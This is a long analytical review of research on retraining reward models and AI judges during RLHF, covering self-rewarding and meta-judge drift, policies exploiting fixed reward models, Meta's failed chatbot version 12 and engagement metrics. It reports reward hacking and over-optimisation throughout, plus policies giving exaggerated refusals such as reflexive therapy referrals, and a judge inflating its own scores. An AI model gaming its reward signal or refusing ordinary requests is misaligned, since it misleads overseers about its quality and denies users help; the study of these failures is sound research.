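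Natural correlations are much weaker than the planted one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the planted data, when only one answer contained the word, that answer won 99.7% of the time. Yet reward models trained on the natural data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs in which one answer had extra jargon. A modest imbalance can apparently cause a substantial error, although other flaws in the training may have contributed.

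Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for behaviours that Dolci, a common open preference dataset, teaches unintentionally. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, to find what distinguished chosen from rejected answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data with DPO. The differences in the data accounted for 90% of the variation between groups of features in how the model's answers changed (R² = 0.9). The model used more decorative formatting and complied with more harmful requests. It also became more sycophantic about speculative physics, which came from a small part of the data.

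This is good evidence that models can learn incidental features alongside intended ones from ordinary preference data. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test the rest of the loop, because they trained once on an existing dataset and didn't collect new labels on the model's outputs. Some of what the model learned also came directly from the labels. If labellers choose answers that comply with harmful requests, a model that learns to comply has learned the behaviour they chose, not an incidental feature.

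The same distinction matters for words that chatbots overuse. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models trained on human feedback use far more than models trained without it, and found that human evaluators preferred texts containing many of them. These words may have spread because people liked them, whereas GPT-4.1 spread the planted word despite disfavoring it.

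The closest natural case is from a production system. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to answers generated without the Nerdy instructions, much as the planted word spread beyond its usual prompts. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training on the model's own outputs, some of which contained the creature words, strengthened the habit.

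The goblin case shows that a verbal habit can grow through several generations of models without anyone intending it. It is less clear that the habit spread because it came with better answers. OpenAI says it had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors, so the judge may have favoured the words themselves. The audit compared answers that happened to contain the words with answers that didn't, and these may also have differed in playfulness. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in those words would separate the two explanations. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data, rather than relying on further rounds to correct the habit.

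Pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature can also serve as training data. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call such pairs "ties" and make each answer equally likely to be labelled the winner. They find that training on carefully chosen ties, such as those where the model's preference is strongest, reduces its reliance on the feature about as much as training on randomly chosen ties, but with fewer pairs.

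To correct the planted bias, a developer could rewrite good answers to remove "AI" and label the rewritten and original versions as equally good. Someone would first have to notice the word. The rewrites would also supply good answers without "AI", which the policy failed to produce in five rounds. Retraining only the judge on them would not change the range of answers the policy produces, and the results with outside reward models show that an unbiased judge can still amplify the policy's habit of using the word. The developer would need to train the policy on the rewritten answers as well.

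## Experiments in which AI verdicts replace human labels

In the planted-bias experiments, the labels came from GPT-4.1, which training never changed, so they could contradict the reward model. Other researchers have removed this independent labeller. In some of their methods the model in training labels its own responses, and in others a program checks each final answer. Retraining can correct a judge only with information that the judge lacks, so correction is hardest in loops that receive no new information from outside.

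### A model that grades its own answers

In the self-rewarding design that Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model grades each of its own responses out of five against a written rubric. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a preference pair, the model trains on these pairs by DPO, and the updated model writes and grades the next batch. The theoretical guarantee for such training covers only growing confidence, so researchers need experiments to check whether the grades stay accurate.

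This design trains the model to write but not to grade. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, therefore added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own gradings and picks the one it judges more accurate. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses that people had ranked, and used no human data after that. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every response 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge then compared the gradings of the response whose scores varied most. In the first two rounds only, the best and worst of these gradings were used as a pair to train the model to grade.

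The table compares this method with a self-rewarding baseline. The win rates are length-corrected and come from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the grader. Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the model ranked a separate set of human-written responses the same way people had.

| Round | Self-rewarding: win rate | Self-rewarding: agreement with people | With meta-judge: win rate | With meta-judge: agreement with people |
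|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 25.5% | 63.2% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 63.0% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 64.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 60.2% | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.0% |

With the meta-judge, the policy's win rate rose by 14 points, but the judge's agreement with people was the same at the end as at the start. Agreement peaked in the second round, which may be partly due to chance, since the test contains only 580 responses to 190 prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest that agreement later fell because the model's responses had become less like the human-written ones in the test. They may be right, but nobody collected human rankings of the newer responses to test this.

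Wu and colleagues also isolated the change in the judge by having the model grade responses from the original Llama model. The mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two rounds. Better responses can't explain any of this rise, because the original model stayed the same throughout.

The meta-judge is the likely cause. In the first round, it preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time, so training on its choices taught the model to give higher scores. The trained model then served as the meta-judge in the second round and preferred the higher score 98% of the time. When two gradings had the same score, it increasingly picked whichever came first. No outside evidence had suggested that the original scores were too low.

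A preference pair depends only on which response scored higher, so higher scores do no harm by themselves. But because the scale stops at five, an average of 4.7 leaves good responses little room to score above mediocre ones, and more of them tie. The model's fractional scores, such as 4.75, partly offset this, although the rubric awards whole points. Wu and colleagues still list the crowding near the top of the scale among the method's main weaknesses.

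The policy could improve without a better judge because picking the best and worst of seven responses is easier than ranking two similar ones. When the final model picked the best and worst of seven responses from the original Llama model, GPT-4 agreed with the order 79% of the time, excluding ties. The self-rewarding baseline reached 78% without any further training as a judge. On 170 pairs not chosen this way, the final model agreed with GPT-4 only 57% of the time and the baseline 53%, when guessing would give 50%. A rising win rate is therefore weak evidence that retraining has corrected the judge.

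But an independent judge can also produce worse results. Wu and colleagues also tried selecting responses with Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model trained separately. After one round, the policy's win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model graded itself. Wu and colleagues suspect that Starling favoured long responses.

### When the newer answer always wins

Mutual-Taught, by Shi and colleagues, labels the updated policy's response as better than the previous policy's. This rule adds information after a good update. If the update improved 65% of responses, 65% of the labels are correct, including some for pairs on which the reward model could only guess. If the update improved only 45% of responses, most of the labels are wrong, and the reward model learns to favour whatever the update made worse.

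Shi and colleagues spread 40,000 prompts over four rounds of policy training and encountered a harmful update. In the table, the reward model's verdict is the share of prompts on which it scored the new policy's response higher than the old policy's.

| Round | Reward model's verdict for the new policy | AlpacaEval-2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
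| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the policy got worse on the benchmark, but the reward model still scored most of its responses above the previous policy's. Labelling the new responses as better would have trained the reward model to give higher scores to the responses of a worse policy.

Shi and colleagues avoided this by stopping when the new policy's win rate, as judged by the reward model, fell below 60%. The reward model was wrong about which policy was better, but the rule still worked because the new policy's lead had narrowed. They chose the threshold knowing that the first round's win rate was 63.5%. A threshold of 55% would have allowed the fourth update, and a policy that exploited the reward model more successfully could pass any threshold.

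Their second safeguard removes only pairs in which the reward model scores the old response more than one standard deviation above the new one. Suppose the standard deviation is one point and the reward model scores the old response half a point higher, which gives it a 62% chance of winning. The filter keeps this pair, and training then raises the new response's score relative to the old one. This corrects the reward model if its preference was wrong but makes it less accurate if its preference was right.

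The paper's convergence proof doesn't resolve this, because it assumes the automatic labels are unbiased. It also shows only that the average score never falls from round to round, and a reward model can raise that average by scoring everything higher.

Shi and colleagues took 2,000 prompts, sampled responses from the policy after two updates, and had the original and retrained reward models each pick the best response to each prompt. GPT-4 increasingly preferred the retrained models' picks. This comes close to a direct test of correction, with GPT-4 as the outside reference. The retrained reward model also helped a different policy, Mistral-7B, which reached a win rate of 46.8% when trained against it and 42.0% when trained against the original. If the reward model had merely adapted to the Llama policy's quirks, it probably wouldn't have helped Mistral.

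Results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, are harder to interpret. The average rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, entirely because the reasoning score rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while changes in the other three categories cancelled out. Shi and colleagues explain that the policy was already strong at reasoning, so comparisons between its old and new responses made good training data. But the policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, fell from 75.2% before training to 70.7% at the end. If the policy was getting worse at mathematics, the rule probably labelled some worse solutions as better, and the reward model's improvement must have another explanation.

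### A reward model trained on its own scores

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method in which the reward model's own scores determine the new labels. SAVE gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the average score the current policy will earn on a prompt. Responses that score above this prediction count as good, and those below it count as bad. Training then pushes the two groups further apart. Early in training, SAVE ignores responses that score close to the prediction, then gradually includes more of them.

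Suppose the predicted average is 2, and three responses score 3.1, 2.2 and 0.9. The method trains the first score up and the third down, and it may leave out the second. This reinforces a correct judgement if the first response is excellent, but makes the error worse if the response scored 3.1 because it falls in a blind spot.

Such labels can still help if the reward model's confident judgements are right more often than its uncertain ones. Strengthening the features behind those confident judgements could then settle some close cases correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and a 4-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks.

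| Training after the initial reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| More training on a fixed preference dataset | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring response beats the lowest | 76.1% |
| Responses compared with the group's actual average | 68.6% |
| Responses compared with the predicted average, policy frozen | 76.5% |
| Responses compared with the predicted average, policy also training | 77.3% |

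The full method gained 1.3 points, while a variant that used the actual average score instead of a predicted one lost more than seven. Wang and colleagues conclude that the learned prediction is essential. One possible reason is that, unless all the scores are equal, the actual average always puts some responses above it and others below, which creates false contrasts between equally good responses. With a predicted average, all the responses can fall on the same side, and the method then skips the prompt.

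They describe a similar problem with pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. If both are correct, the reward model still has to widen the gap between their scores, which it can do only by learning differences in presentation.

The gains were also uneven, with the largest on tests of subtle errors and difficult judgements. On PPE Preference, a benchmark built from people's votes between chatbot answers, accuracy rose only from 68.4% to 68.6%, and with a different policy it fell to 67.5%.

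Wang and colleagues argue that policy training supplies useful data because it leads the policy towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. But correcting these errors also requires correct labels, and here the faulty reward model labels the responses itself. In their theory, they assume that the policy moves towards such errors and that the reward model's loss rises as it does, but they don't establish that the new labels are right.

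There is some evidence that the policy and reward model did not just develop a standard that only they share. Wang and colleagues trained a fresh policy against the final reward model. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 54.2%, compared with 53.3% for the policy trained alongside the reward model and 51.7% for one trained against the original reward model. But the fresh policy started from the same model as the others, so it may have had the same tendencies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human preference study.

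### Labels from an answer checker

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that checks final answers in mathematics to retrain a reward model while that model is training the policy. The reward model takes the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is right. Moonshot AI similarly kept updating Kimi K2's critic on tasks with checkable results.

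Using the program's verdicts directly as labels would introduce errors. In tests, 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses because it often failed to find answers in unexpected formats. Of the 738 responses it rejected, 204 were correct.

Hong and colleagues avoid treating those rejections as errors. At each step, the good example is one of the policy's responses that the program accepts. A language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the program checks that the rewritten answer no longer matches. The reward model trains on this pair. Training skips any question without a valid pair.

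Two small policies were trained for ten passes over 10,000 problems and tested on five mathematics benchmarks with known answers. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Answer-checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Retrained reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

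The 29.2% figure is the average of the five scores Hong and colleagues report for that policy. Their table gives 38.9%, which doesn't match those scores.

The fixed reward model showed the pattern expected from over-optimisation. After about 120 training steps, its average score jumped to nearly the maximum of 1, while the policy's accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. With retraining, the average score stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The benchmark's correct answers came from neither model, so this is strong evidence that retraining prevented the policy from exploiting the reward model.

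It is less clear how this works, because the wrong examples are rewritten versions of correct responses, so the reward model never trains on the policy's actual exploit labelled as wrong. Perhaps the pairs teach it to give more weight to the final answer, since the rewritten response otherwise resembles the original. Hong and colleagues didn't test this with a comparison that used the same amount of extra training on pairs that didn't come from the current policy.

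The benefit of retraining would not have shown up on a fixed benchmark. The reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of labelled mathematical responses, was 89.4% before policy training and stayed around 89.7% throughout. A reward model that was not retrained had almost the same accuracy but led to a collapse. The difference came from how each model scored the unusual responses that the policy had learned to write, and VerifyBench contains few of those.

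The advantage over the answer-checking program itself was only about half a point, and without repeated runs it's unclear how much of that was chance. A developer who has such a program could therefore use it as the reward and skip the reward model. Retraining is more valuable when a program can verify some good responses but can't score everything the policy writes.

### One set of weights for policy and judge

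Cooper keeps the policy and reward model separate, whereas a self-rewarding model uses the same weights for both. Ziegler and colleagues tried to share weights in 2019 by training one network to write text and predict human preferences. They hoped that learning to write would improve its predictions and that sharing would save computation. They couldn't get it to work, because the policy trained on about two million samples while people had supplied at most 60,000 labels. To keep the predictions accurate throughout policy training, they had to reuse the same labels many times, and the network overfitted to them.

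AI labels and unit tests remove this shortage because they can supply a verdict for every response. But sharing can fail for another reason, as Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) found with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They trained only an adapter, a set of added weights equal to about 1% of the model. In one run, the adapter learned only from a reward supplied by unit tests. In another, it also learned to choose the better of two programs and to repair programs that had failed their tests.

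After five rounds, the KL divergence from the starting model was about 34 times as large with the extra tasks (0.082) as without them (0.0024), even though the run with the extra tasks had a higher KL coefficient. The programs sampled for training in that run also shrank from an average of 185 tokens to 95, while those in the other run stayed near 180. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that the tasks pulled the shared weights in incompatible directions, since choosing between two programs takes a single token and writing one takes many.

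On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems not used in training, the model trained with the extra tasks solved 77.1% at the first attempt, while the other model solved 79.6%, the same as before training. The gap is about four problems, and each run used only one random seed, so Batjargal and Tomuro don't claim it is statistically significant. The extra tasks also added training steps, and no control run had the same number of steps without them. In a shorter preliminary experiment, a stronger version of the extra training lowered the HumanEval score but gave the best first-attempt score on unseen problems from the training benchmark.

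This experiment is evidence of interference between tasks, but it can't show a policy exploiting a changing judge, because unit tests, not the model's comparisons, determined the reward throughout. The comparisons were also a small part of the extra training, with one-twentieth of the weight given to repairing code. Batjargal and Tomuro don't report how accurate the comparisons were. They recommend separate adapters for writing and judging, which they haven't tested.

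When the policy and the judge share weights, developers can't train the policy without also changing the judge. In the third and fourth rounds of Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on pairs of responses, yet its judgements kept changing. Its agreement with people fell from 66.6% to 63.0%, while its agreement with GPT-4 on the responses it scored highest and lowest rose from 72% to 79%, so the results don't settle whether the judge improved.

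### A frozen critic that also failed

If a changing judge causes a failure, freezing the judge should prevent it. Li and Shi (2026) tested this in *RLVP* with agents that carry out customer-service tasks under rules, such as checking a condition before acting. In one run, a program penalised each action that broke a rule. In two others, a critic copied from the policy model decided which actions to penalise. The critic changed along with the policy in one of these runs and stayed frozen in the other.

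| Source of penalties | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.38 | 33% |
| Critic that changes with the policy | 0.94 | 0% |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 | 0% |

The frozen critic did no better, so the failure doesn't require the critic to change. Li and Shi blame ordinary judging errors. The critic caught every violation, but 6% of the actions it flagged broke no rule. Penalising good actions could teach an agent to avoid steps the task requires.

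The comparison is stronger evidence against one explanation than for the other. Li and Shi didn't add the same proportion of false alarms to the program's penalties, which would have tested whether 6% is enough to cause the failure. The program's results also varied greatly across the three runs, with an average success rate of 33% and a standard deviation of 47 points, as one complete success and two complete failures would produce. With so few runs, even the program's advantage in task success is uncertain.

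Penalties also risk teaching an agent to do nothing, because inaction avoids them. In a separate theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi trained a model only with penalties for errors, and it stopped making useful attempts in all three runs. A critic that sometimes penalises correct actions might strengthen this tendency, whether or not the critic changes during training.

Li and Shi also found that a critic useful for analysis can fail as a reward. On a benchmark of airline customer-service tasks, the policy model was much better than written rules at identifying failed attempts that broke none of those rules. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.63, against 0.23 for the rules. But when the critic's verdicts served as the reward, the agent's measured success fell from 1% to zero over 20 training rounds. Training on actual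 task results raised it from 9% to 50%. They report no frozen critic for this benchmark, so the result could reflect judging errors, exploitation or changes in the critic.

A critic that shares the policy's weights can also miss the policy's mistakes. In further tests, the critic almost never flagged cases where the agent had overwritten a file without reading it first, even when its instructions included the rule against doing so. Larger critics had the same problem. Using the same model to judge more of its own actions would produce more labels but leave these violations unpenalized.

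### A fixed critic that fell behind

Freezing a critic can cause problems when the agent improves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve by revising their prompts, tools and memory while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. After each round, a language model studies failed attempts and writes criteria that describe what went wrong and guide the next revisions.

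Outside information comes from task results, which the benchmarks' own evaluators supply. An AI judge marks which criteria each attempt met, without seeing whether the attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues then prioritize criteria that the agent breaks more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. If the agent learns to satisfy a criterion superficially while still failing the task, that criterion no longer distinguishes success from failure and loses its priority. Results on separate validation tasks determine whether a proposed revision goes ahead.

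With Qwen3.5-35B, agents that used evolving criteria succeeded on an average of 53.7% of unseen tasks across five subjects. Agents that kept the first round's criteria succeeded on 44.4%, slightly less than the 45.8% for agents that revised themselves without criteria. Chen and colleagues conclude that the old criteria directed revisions at problems the agent no longer had.

The fixed criteria did better than no criteria in information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics. Their average was lower because they did worse in office work, where the success rate was 34%, compared with 44% without criteria, and in writing code, where it was 57%, compared with 65%. The evolving criteria helped more consistently, giving the best or joint best result on unseen tasks in every subject.

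The criteria could describe real faults and still be poor guidance once those faults were rare. This failure differs from over-optimisation because it didn't require the agent to find responses that the criteria wrongly rewarded.

### Drift, error and missing measurements

Wu and colleagues' results come closest to showing joint drift. Their judge gave rising scores to unchanged responses, and the meta-judge became far more likely to endorse high scores, but the judge's agreement with human rankings did not lastingly improve. The policy's benchmark results still improved, so a judge can help the policy even while its scoring drifts.

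| Study | What determines the new labels | Who or what checked the result | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The model's own verdicts | People's rankings and GPT-4 | Drift in the judge, with a better policy |
| Shi and colleagues | Which policy is newer | GPT-4 and labelled benchmarks | Some correction, then a harmful update |
| Wang and colleagues | The reward model's own scores | Labelled benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini | A small gain, with drift largely untested |
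| Hong and colleagues | An answer-checking program | Benchmark answer keys | Retraining prevented exploitation |
| Batjargal and Tomuro | Unit tests | Unseen programming problems | Interference between tasks |
| Li and Shi | The critic's own verdicts | A program that checks rules | Failure without a changing critic |
| Chen and colleagues | AI criteria, ranked using task results | Unseen tasks | A fixed critic became less useful |

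The loops with checkable answers have a clearer record than self-labelling, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because errors on their tasks are easier to detect and researchers can measure success without using another language model as a judge. Self-labelling might look better on mathematics, or worse if people checked its results on open-ended questions. None of these experiments runs both kinds of loop on the same task with the same starting models.

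The missing measurements would often take little extra work. Hong and colleagues had a known answer for every training problem, so they could have scored the same late responses with the original and retrained reward models and counted each model's errors. Wang and colleagues could have asked people to compare a few hundred responses from the final policy, especially those on which the old and new reward models disagreed. If people sided with the new model, the self-made labels would have corrected it. If they sided with the old one, retraining would have made the reward model less accurate on the policy's own responses even though its benchmark average rose.

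## Reports from large-scale training

Companies that train chatbots at scale regularly collect human judgments of the newest policy's responses, which most of the self-labelling experiments lacked. Several have published accounts of how they use these judgments to update their reward models. These accounts are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because developers change many things at once and choose what to disclose, but they cover far larger models and labelling budgets than the simulations.

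### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and a 52-billion-parameter policy about once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose between two responses at each turn.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In the split-half test, where one reward model trained the policy and another evaluated it, the two agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. They attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the training data. Because a trained policy writes such responses, they added comparisons of its outputs to the old data before each retraining. To keep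 some variety in the data, they showed crowdworkers responses from several snapshots of the policy at once.

The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the earliest models, 70% of pairs whose responses an earlier reward model had helped select, and 67% of pairs from the refreshed policies. Bai and colleagues think agreement fell because better responses are harder to tell apart. That is plausible, but these figures can't show whether refreshing improved the reward model, because they compare one model's accuracy on three different sets of pairs. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still didn't match the reward models' predictions.

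Bai and colleagues provided better evidence with a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the early models and another on the same number, drawn equally from early models, selected responses and refreshed policies. They then trained a policy against each with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had seen fresh samples. Extra labels can't explain this preference, but different prompts might explain part of it, since each policy trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons. Crowdworkers also supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, so a policy could have seemed better by appealing to a bias they shared.

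Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues had a problem that more labels of the same kind could not fix. Many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two responses. The reward model learned from these choices what to avoid, but very little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. It therefore scored flat refusals near the top, and training did not push the policy toward anything better. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best response instead of the worst.

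### Llama 2's check for divergence

Meta followed the same routine with far more data for *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators supplied over a million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. It updated the reward models because their accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". Meta drew the two responses in each pair from different model variants and included the previous version alongside the new one in the next batch. This added contrast and showed whether annotators preferred the new version.

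Meta's researchers were aware that a policy might learn to exploit the reward model it was trained against, so they also scored its outputs with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. The two models' scores didn't diverge, and the researchers suggested that repeatedly updating their reward model may be helping to prevent divergence. They didn't report results for a policy trained without the updates, so this remains a hypothesis. The check also wasn't fully independent, because Meta's own reward models were trained partly on public preference data and could have learned the same errors.

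Other results in the report suggest that Meta's reward models may have been biased towards its policy. The latest version beat ChatGPT on more than 60% of prompts when GPT-4 was the judge, but by a smaller margin than when Meta's reward models were. In Meta's human evaluation of helpfulness, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of those that had a winner. The advantage over ChatGPT was therefore largest with the reward models and smallest with human raters, as one would expect if the policy had adapted to the reward models. But the human evaluation used different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

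The annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred one response to the other. The helpfulness reward model matched them on 80.7% of pairs where one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. As the policy improved, annotators rated more pairs as nearly equal, which by itself would lower a reward model's average accuracy.

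Up to the third version, Meta trained each policy only on the best responses from the version just before it, and found that this made the third version worse at writing rhyming poems. The researchers report that adding top responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but they give no figures. Later simulations by Wolf and colleagues favoured keeping old preference pairs when retraining the reward model.

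### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The most detailed recent account is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed these versions from early 2024 to spring 2025. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight on the public product.

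The main training signal comes from human annotators, who see a character's description and the conversation so far and choose the more engaging of two responses. For "static" data they read a logged conversation, while for "interactive" data they chat with the character and judge responses as they go. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B trains on all the pairs collected so far. The next chat model starts again from Llama 3.1 70B, learns to imitate high-scoring responses, and then trains by reinforcement learning against the new reward model.

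Meta then compares the new version with the current one in a seven-day live A/B test. Nie and colleagues report two outcomes, each as a percentage change from the control group. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week when a person used the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used it.

### How quickly the reward models went out of date

Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on batches of human comparisons collected before and after each model's training. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators on the newest batch in its training data and on the next batch.

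| Training data up to | Static chats: newest batch | Static chats: next batch | Interactive chats: newest batch | Interactive chats: next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | not tested | 66.9% | not tested |

Across all later batches, accuracy was roughly 55–60% on static chats and 50–55% on interactive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Other developers have seen similar figures. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), a reward model trained on other language models' responses agreed with human assessors on only 56% of response pairs from the model it was meant to train.

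Retraining brought the reward model closer to the annotators. On the December batch, the November model was right on 61.9% of static pairs and the December model on 74.2%. On interactive pairs, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. Both models were scored on the same new pairs against human judgments, so this is direct evidence of correction. Accuracy on older batches did not fall. Nie and colleagues credit this to annotation guidelines that changed very little, though stable guidelines would also preserve any bias they contain.

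It is less clear that changes in the policy made the old reward models inaccurate. The September model's accuracy was 57.2% on the October batch, 55.8% on the November batch and 57.5% on the December batch. It should have kept falling if each new policy version had moved the responses further from that model's training data. The batches may also have differed in their characters, their annotators or the product's features, which would give the retrained models an advantage even if the policy had not changed. Meta could separate these causes by having the same annotators, in the same week, compare the old and new policies' responses to the same prompts.

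Noisy labels also make a reward model look worse than it is. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair. During training, the reward model's accuracy against one annotator chosen at random stayed between 59% and 60%, but its accuracy on pairs where all three agreed rose from 67% to about 71%.

Before training, Nie and colleagues also remove pairs whose responses differ too much in features such as length or number of emojis. This stops the reward model from learning that longer is better. But pairs of equal length, like pairs with identical style, can't correct a reward model that already favours long responses.

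### The failure of version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, is a rare published example of over-optimisation in a product. The table covers all eight versions Meta tested after the launch. The win rate is how often the reward model rated the new version's response above the previous version's.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
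|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The reward model gave version 12 the highest win rate of any version on prompts from user traffic, but rated the previous version higher on internal traffic, which comes from conversations with staff and contractors. Live users' engagement supported the internal result. Its breadth hardly changed, and its depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval about −5.6% to −0.2%).

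Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and had overfitted the policy to the user traffic in the reward model's training data. A second kind of reward model, which reads both responses together instead of scoring them separately, didn't expose the problem. It preferred version 12 on 66.8% of prompts from user traffic. Both kinds were trained on Meta's preference data, so they could easily share errors.

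The internal result did give a warning, but the reason is uncertain. Nie and colleagues describe the result in one place as the reward model's win rate on internal traffic and in another as the win rate from a model trained on internal traffic, so either a change of prompts or a separately trained judge may have revealed the fault.

After this failure, Meta decided that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and that a large gap between user and internal traffic is a warning sign. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, had treated a win rate below 60% as the signal to stop.

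The published results give little support to the 65% limit. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but their appendix lists version 14's win rate as 68.1%. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 exceeded 65% and did well too. The three versions above the limit raised depth by 8.8% on average, compared with 6.6% for the five below it.

The gap between the two win rates looks more useful. It was largest for version 12, at 27 points, and next largest for version 14, at 11 points. The internal win rate is informative by itself too, since the three versions with the lowest rates also had the three weakest results for breadth. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that it is better to check the judge on conversations unlike its training data than to cap its win rate.

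By the time of the recovery in version 13, Meta had a newer reward model, but it had also optimised less aggressively and changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis. The recovery therefore doesn't show that retraining fixed the fault.

### A habit the judge could not see

Nie and colleagues also found that a policy can acquire a behavior that its reward model doesn't reward. They removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

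They attribute this to the training prompts. A language model tends to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and many of those messages contained emojis. Alternatively, lively responses may have scored well and happened to contain more emojis, much as good answers came with the word "AI" in the planted-bias experiments. Both explanations imply that a more accurate reward model would not remove the habit. Meta also began to clean up the prompts and now tracks stylistic features at each stage of training.

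### Whether engagement counts as endorsement

Live users are an outside reference in one respect, because retraining a reward model doesn't change how Meta counts their visits. But the tests measure use, and people sometimes use things more than they would like to. Suppose a character answers every message with warm praise and another question. A lonely user might talk to it for two hours every night. That would count as a success on engagement depth, even if the user wished at the end of the week that they had spent the evenings with friends.

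Engagement is arguably still worth counting. Most people chat with these characters for fun or company and nobody makes them come back, so continued use is some evidence that they value the product. A week of their behaviour may also reveal more than an annotator's choice between two lines of dialogue. But engagement is poor evidence about the conversations people find hard to stop, and a seven-day test may end before boredom or regret appears.

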